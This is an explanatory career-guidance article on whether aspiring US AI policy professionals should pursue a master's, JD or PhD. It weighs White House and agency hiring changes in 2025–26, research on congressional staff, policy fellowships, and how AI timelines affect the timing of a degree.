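The Executive Office of the President, usually called the White House, has about 2,000 staff in more than 20 offices. Those most involved in AI include the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the National Security Council and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and regulations. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 10% of White House staff are political appointees and the rest are career civil servants. Few people start their policy careers in the White House.

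Elite credentials carry more weight under some presidents than others. According to 80,000 Hours, 41% of mid- and senior-level White House staff had Ivy League degrees under President Biden, compared with 21% in President Trump's first term. These figures cover Ivy League degrees of any type, including bachelor's degrees, so they can't show whether a JD from Yale is worth more than an MPP from Harvard. But the difference between administrations makes it risky to pay a large premium for a famous name in the hope of a White House job, since someone who starts a JD in autumn 2027 will graduate under a president who hasn't been elected yet.

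Almost 90% of employees at the White House's Office of Management and Budget have a graduate degree, according to a workforce report that 80,000 Hours cites. The type of degree seems to matter less. One reviewer of 80,000 Hours' master's guide knew several White House staff who had international relations degrees but worked entirely on domestic policy. The reviewer saw the degree mainly as a signal of intelligence and a general understanding of government.

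Location may matter as well as prestige. In 2011, four of the five universities that White House staff had most often attended were in Washington. That figure is old, but it fits the general advice to study and work in the city at the same time.

The president's team fills about 4,000 political appointments across the executive branch, almost always with people who have ties to the president's party, and no degree makes up for the wrong politics. Law degrees are common near the top, and 80,000 Hours lists seven members of Biden's cabinet who had one, including Gina Raimondo, who ran the Commerce Department. But 80,000 Hours chose those examples to show what lawyers can achieve, and Raimondo had also been governor of Rhode Island.

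Most White House jobs also require a security clearance. Only US citizens can get one, and the process can take more than a year.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the workforce at 22 large agencies fell by nearly 256,000, with losses ranging from about 1% at Homeland Security to over 45% at the Department of Education (GAO, 2026). Across the government, more than 300,000 people left in 2025 and about 68,000 joined, or fewer than one hire for every four departures, according to FedManager's *OPM Launches New Federal Workforce Data Website, Updates Telework Guidance*.

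The hiring limits affected some fields more than others. GAO's *Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) lists exemptions for jobs in national security, immigration enforcement and public safety, so someone interested in military AI or export controls may find more openings than someone interested in AI in schools. Managers may also need higher-level approval to hire. Under OPM's guide, recruiters filling an attorney position should check that the agency's Strategic Hiring Committee has approved it and that the annual staffing plan includes it.

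The administration has also told agencies to hire based on skills. OPM's guidance for attorney posts recommends writing tests, work samples and structured interviews. It also encourages agencies to consider filling some GS-13 and GS-14 attorney posts at lower grades, which could help new law graduates. A degree still helps an applicant meet the minimum standards, but someone who can't write a clear memo under time pressure may now fail the assessments that follow.

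Agency leaders may also hold a final interview to check a candidate's "organizational fit and alignment". OPM tells them to avoid considerations unrelated to merit, but some analysts argue that the administration's hiring policies bring political vetting into career posts.

Career jobs have become less secure too. A January 2025 executive order revived a plan to make it easier to dismiss civil servants in posts that influence policy, a category called Schedule Policy/Career. Applicants can ask whether a job falls into this category. The share of federal employees with union representation has dropped from 56% to about 38%.

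The Presidential Management Fellowship no longer exists, although 80,000 Hours still lists it as a way into the White House. President Carter created it in 1977 to bring people with graduate degrees into government. On 19 February 2025, the White House's *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025) ordered its end. By March, agencies had dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025).

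OPM's *Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025) removed the programme's rules on 11 August 2025 and required the remaining fellows, fewer than 650, to move into other federal jobs or leave by 1 July 2026. OPM argued that agencies could recruit the same people through other programmes, and expected to save about $1.8 million a year. One alternative is a hiring authority for college graduates, for which OPM (2026) issued rules in February. Applicants must still meet the usual standards, and a 15% cap limits how many people agencies can appoint this way.

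### Is it better to get the degree before joining an agency?

Some Washington practitioners advise finishing any planned graduate degree before joining an agency, to avoid starting at too low a level. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 guide, generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influencing AI policy, because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time. It makes an exception for people who already have a lot of relevant experience from outside government.

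The pay example suggests that a degree only partly solves this problem. A master's lets someone skip GS-5 and GS-7, but earning one takes about as long as the fastest promotion through those grades, and everyone still needs experience to rise beyond GS-11. The better reason to avoid a junior job is that the work may be unrelated to AI and teach little about how policy gets made.

So the advice is sound for a new graduate whose only offer is a GS-5 job processing applications. It is much weaker for someone offered a GS-7 or GS-9 post at CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security. With so little hiring, they may not get that chance again after two years of study, and the work counts towards the next grade. They can do a master's later, and the agency may pay for it, which would spare them most of the borrowing.

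## How far can experience replace a degree, and does the pace of AI matter?

Experience can completely replace a graduate degree in some jobs. Congressional offices promote people who have only a bachelor's, and federal grade rules let relevant work count instead of study. It's harder to say whether someone who skipped graduate school would have gone further with a degree, because people who get graduate degrees differ from those who don't.

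### Why senior officials' degrees prove little

80,000 Hours suggests looking up the education of senior policymakers you admire, and expects most to have a graduate degree. This is a quick way to learn what is normal at that level. But ability, money or ambition may explain both the degree and the success, as with congressional pay.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 people start junior policy jobs, and 200 of them are unusually ambitious. Of the ambitious group, 60% get a graduate degree and 30% reach a senior post. Of the other 800, 20% get a degree and 5% reach a senior post. Even if the degree changes nobody's chances, about 16% of degree holders would reach a senior post, compared with about 8% of everyone else, so the degree would appear to double a person's chances.

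Degrees surely help some people, if only because some employers require them. But looking only at successful officials leaves out everyone who earned the same degree and never got a senior job. Stories about chiefs of staff who never went to graduate school likewise leave out staffers who couldn't advance without a graduate degree.

### What experienced staff add in Congress

Research on congressional staff gives a better idea of what experience is worth. In *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) scored House members on how far their bills got, giving important bills more weight and setting the average score at 1. They also added up the years each member's legislative staff had worked in Congress. They then compared members with themselves at different times between 1997 and 2013, which removes lasting differences between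 members, such as how much they care about passing laws.

For the average member, a more experienced staff made little difference, and the small gain could have been due to chance. Committee chairs and first-term members benefited more. Among chairs, an extra 7.5 years of combined staff experience was associated with a score one point higher, roughly equal to one more major bill becoming law. Among first-term members, five extra years were associated with a score about 11% higher, though the plausible range ran from just above zero to 21%.

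The clearest result was that members scored about 17% higher (plausible range 5% to 29%) when their longest-serving legislative staffer had five more years of experience in Congress. Hiring more legislative staff, or spending more on them, was not linked to higher scores, so one veteran seems to help a member more than several newcomers.

Crosson and colleagues compare each member across terms to address the objection that keen lawmakers keep better staff. They go too far in arguing that this fully answers the objection, because a member might become keener over time, or hire a veteran when a bill already has good prospects. They also couldn't use this method for first-term members, who had no earlier terms to compare, and they studied members' own staff, not committee staff.

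More recent work suggests a good staffer can make a difference quickly. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025) uses House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 to follow about 2,800 staff who changed offices. If an office starts producing more bills when someone arrives, and their old office produces fewer, that person was probably productive. By this method, staff account for about 40% of the gap in bills between high- and low-output offices. The effect appears in the quarter a staffer arrives and disappears in the quarter they leave.

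The people who changed offices had longer careers than most House staff, so the result doesn't show that a newcomer would have the same effect. Most staff had almost no effect on the number of bills, partly because most don't work on legislation. The main measure counts bills that a member introduced or co-sponsored from the start, and most bills die in committee. Kao and Ji found that offices whose staff varied in background, including education, were modestly more productive. This mildly supports bringing training that an office lacks, whichever degree provides it.

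Both studies show that skill learned on the job has value, but neither tests whether experience can replace a degree, because neither compares similar people with and without a degree. The experience with the clearest benefit also takes a long time to build. In 2013–14, the longest-serving legislative staffer in an average House office had worked in Congress for seven years, which is longer than most PhDs take.

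### When to study, and what to do first

80,000 Hours advises working for one to three years before graduate school, partly to find out what you like. It describes graduate school as a "career reset", after which employers care less about unrelated earlier jobs, so a job that doesn't work out does less harm before the degree than after it. Students with some experience also get more from their classes and have a better chance of financial aid. The average policy master's student is about 26 and has worked for around three years.

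The new loan limits strengthen this advice, because someone who works first can save money, apply for scholarships, or find an employer who will pay for the degree.

80,000 Hours lists several reasons to go to graduate school sooner. The most important are needing a way into policy after years in another field, or being unable to get relevant work without a degree. A biologist who has applied for twenty policy jobs without an interview may gain a lot from a master's, because it gives access to internships open only to graduate students. A legislative assistant who already covers technology for a senator has less to gain. Chris Blattman makes a similar point about famous universities, which he thinks matter most to ambitious people who have little experience or are changing careers, and much less to people with a long record in the field.

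In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours says that work in industry, technical research or another field related to AI is often worth more than a generic policy background. Someone who has tested AI models for a company can tell a committee which proposed tests are feasible, but a new MPP graduate probably can't. However, 80,000 Hours also says that senior government jobs often require or strongly prefer a graduate degree. It lists knowledge of how institutions work and the ability to build trust as necessary skills, and an engineer may lack both.

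80,000 Hours generally sees internships, fellowships and junior jobs as additions to a master's rather than replacements for one. That makes sense for someone who wants to move between Congress, agencies and think tanks, but it's less convincing for someone who could get their next two jobs with that experience alone.

### How fellowships replace a degree or build on one

A policy fellowship pays someone to work in a government office or think tank, usually for a year or two. The fellow also gets training and contacts, and the office gets an extra member of staff at little or no cost. The three best-known fellowships for people interested in AI policy have very different degree requirements.

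The Horizon Fellowship, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, is the most open. According to a notice from Rutgers University, the 2027 programme accepts people at every career stage, including undergraduates who will finish by summer 2027, and requires no policy experience. Fellows earn from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience. They start with ten weeks of part-time remote training, so they can keep a job or finish a degree during it.

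TechCongress places people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices. Its *Application & Fellowship Resources* requires at least two years of experience after a bachelor's for the early-career fellowship, and counts each year of graduate study as a year of experience. So a programmer with two years at a software company can apply, as can a classmate who spent those years on a computer science master's, but a new bachelor's graduate with only internships can't. People with technical training who are now studying law or public policy are also eligible, so they can add the fellowship to a JD or MPP.

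Applicants for a fellowship run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) need either a doctorate in a natural science, social science, computing or engineering, or an engineering master's and three years of professional experience. According to Grantable's *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant*, a JD doesn't count as a doctorate. AAAS told 80,000 Hours that people with a computer science master's from an engineering school and three years in industry may qualify, but that reviewers decide.

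| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum education | Final-year undergraduates can apply | No set degree, but technical knowledge is essential | Doctorate, or engineering master's |
| Minimum experience | None in policy | Two years, including graduate study | None with a doctorate; three years with a master's |
| Who can work | Anyone eligible to work in the US | US citizens and some people brought to the US as children | US citizens |
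| Placements | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | Congress | Mostly agencies, some in Congress |
| Length | One to two years | About 10 to 13 months | One year, often renewable in agencies such as the State Department |

AAAS is by far the largest of these programmes in government, but few of its fellows work on AI in Congress. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) lists 148 fellows for 2025–26, including 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. Six of those in Congress belonged to a special AI group. TechCongress's *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows placed in 2026. A PhD isn't worth doing just to qualify for the AAAS fellowship, since Horizon and TechCongress can lead to similar offices years earlier.

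Too much education can also rule people out. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the government, has a science policy fellowship for recent graduates. The fellowship excludes anyone with a degree above a master's, according to IDA's *Who Should Apply*.

Aleena Khan, who manages recruitment at TechCongress, calls the fellowship "essentially, a master's in Congress" in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. The comparison is fair as a description of the training, because fellows spend three weeks learning about procedure, oversight and memo writing, then help draft bills and prepare hearings. But a fellowship does not meet a formal degree requirement, and a think tank that asks for a master's may or may not accept the work as experience instead.

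### Do fellowships lead to jobs?

Fellowships report good results for their alumni. About a third of TechCongress fellows stay in government, a third join think tanks or other civil society groups, and a third return to industry in more policy-related jobs. Horizon says in its call for 2026 fellows, reposted in PCDN's *2026 horizon fellowship*, that all its alumni had gone on to full-time policy or public service jobs or to graduate programmes. For those who went on to graduate study, the fellowship didn't replace a degree.

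These figures have the same weakness as lists of senior officials' degrees, because fellowships choose people who were likely to do well anyway. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, made a fairer comparison in *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, using data on more than 2,000 applicants to four US programmes. It compared fellows with finalists who didn't become fellows. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job in the year after the programme, and were still more likely to have one up to eight years after starting.

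That is stronger evidence than anything available on policy master's degrees. The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025) also tracks how each group's employment changed over time, which helps account for differences between the groups that existed before the fellowship. But the programmes may still have picked the finalists with the best prospects. The study counts any federal, state or local government job, however junior, and the programmes weren't specifically about AI. It also can't show whether fellows did better than they would have with a master's.

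Places are too scarce to plan a career around, but shorter programmes are another way to start. The Horizon Institute also runs a virtual AI policy course from September to May that requires no minimum education or experience, according to the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers three months in Washington, from 18 January to 9 April, with no strict degree requirement. Either could help someone test their interest in policy before paying for a degree.

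### What if the key decisions come soon?

If AI advances quickly, a long degree might end after the most important choices have been made. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours advised people who expect the key AI policy decisions within three to five years to consider short or part-time master's degrees over JDs and PhDs. It also suggested fellowships and congressional jobs.

Three to five years from that date is late 2028 to late 2030, or late 2029 to late 2031 if counted from December 2026. Someone who starts studying in autumn 2027 would finish a two-year master's in 2029, a JD in 2030 and a PhD in 2032 or 2033. The master's graduate would probably arrive in time for some of the decisions, the JD graduate for fewer, and the PhD graduate for none.

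The table shows how much this depends on one's forecast, assuming that important decisions are spread evenly over either five or twenty years from January 2027 and that students graduate mid-year.

| Degree | Graduation | Decisions still to come, if spread over 2027–31 | Decisions still to come, if spread over 2027–46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's | 2029 | 50% | 88% |
| JD | 2030 | 30% | 83% |
| PhD | 2032 or 2033 | None | 68% to 73% |

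To be worth the extra year, a JD would have to make someone about two-thirds more effective than a master's would under the five-year forecast, but only 6% more effective under the twenty-year forecast. Someone who thinks the two forecasts are equally likely would need the JD to make them about 22% more effective. A gain that large could be realistic for a person who wants to draft regulations, but not for someone who would do the same job with either degree.

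The table makes all three degrees look better than they should, because new graduates rarely have much influence. House staff who get promoted typically take two to three years to reach a policy job. A master's graduate who starts in an entry-level job in 2029 might reach one in 2031 or 2032, while someone who starts in early 2027 could reach one by 2029 or 2030. The argument for hurrying therefore counts against a full-time master's as well as a JD. It counts much less against Georgetown's evening MPP, which would finish in 2030 but let the student work in policy throughout.

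In a note to the same article, 80,000 Hours says that investing in some skills, contacts and credentials is often still worthwhile unless someone is highly confident that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) is fairly likely by 2027. It adds that people tend to overestimate how long they need to become useful in AI policy. Its master's guide supports training more strongly, saying that urgency is rarely a decisive reason to reject a policy master's. But that guide reflects older conditions, and urgency matters more when the student has to borrow heavily.

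### Are the decisions really about to happen?

AI capabilities advanced quickly in 2026, so it's reasonable to take the short forecast seriously. Lawmakers have also begun to act. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and New York followed within months. In December 2025, an executive order aimed to weaken state AI laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but none has passed. The biggest federal decisions could therefore come while a student who starts in 2027 is still in school.

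They may also come suddenly. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and officials turned to established biosecurity specialists when COVID-19 arrived. People who start learning about an issue during a crisis are usually too late to help with the first response. This favours building expertise and contacts early, but either a job or a degree in Washington can provide them.

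However, the first law on an issue is rarely the last. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the opioid crisis. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the main threat. If AI regulation follows a similar course, people who graduate in 2030 or later will have plenty of work, including lawyers who can rewrite failed rules.

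The case for hurrying is strongest if early choices about AI will be hard to reverse. 80,000 Hours thinks the most important moments will probably come when companies or governments first deploy systems powerful enough to lock in a particular future. Someone who agrees should give the next few years extra weight. A longer degree is reasonable for someone who expects repeated rounds of regulation, provided they have a clear use for it.

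People who can't decide between these forecasts can apply to policy master's programs while looking for policy work, then choose once they know what jobs and scholarships are on offer. Most master's applications for autumn 2027 are due between December 2026 and February 2027, and some universities let successful applicants defer. TechCongress will open its next applications in summer 2027 for fellowships starting in January 2028, and its early-career fellows would finish before a full-time master's student who started in autumn 2027.
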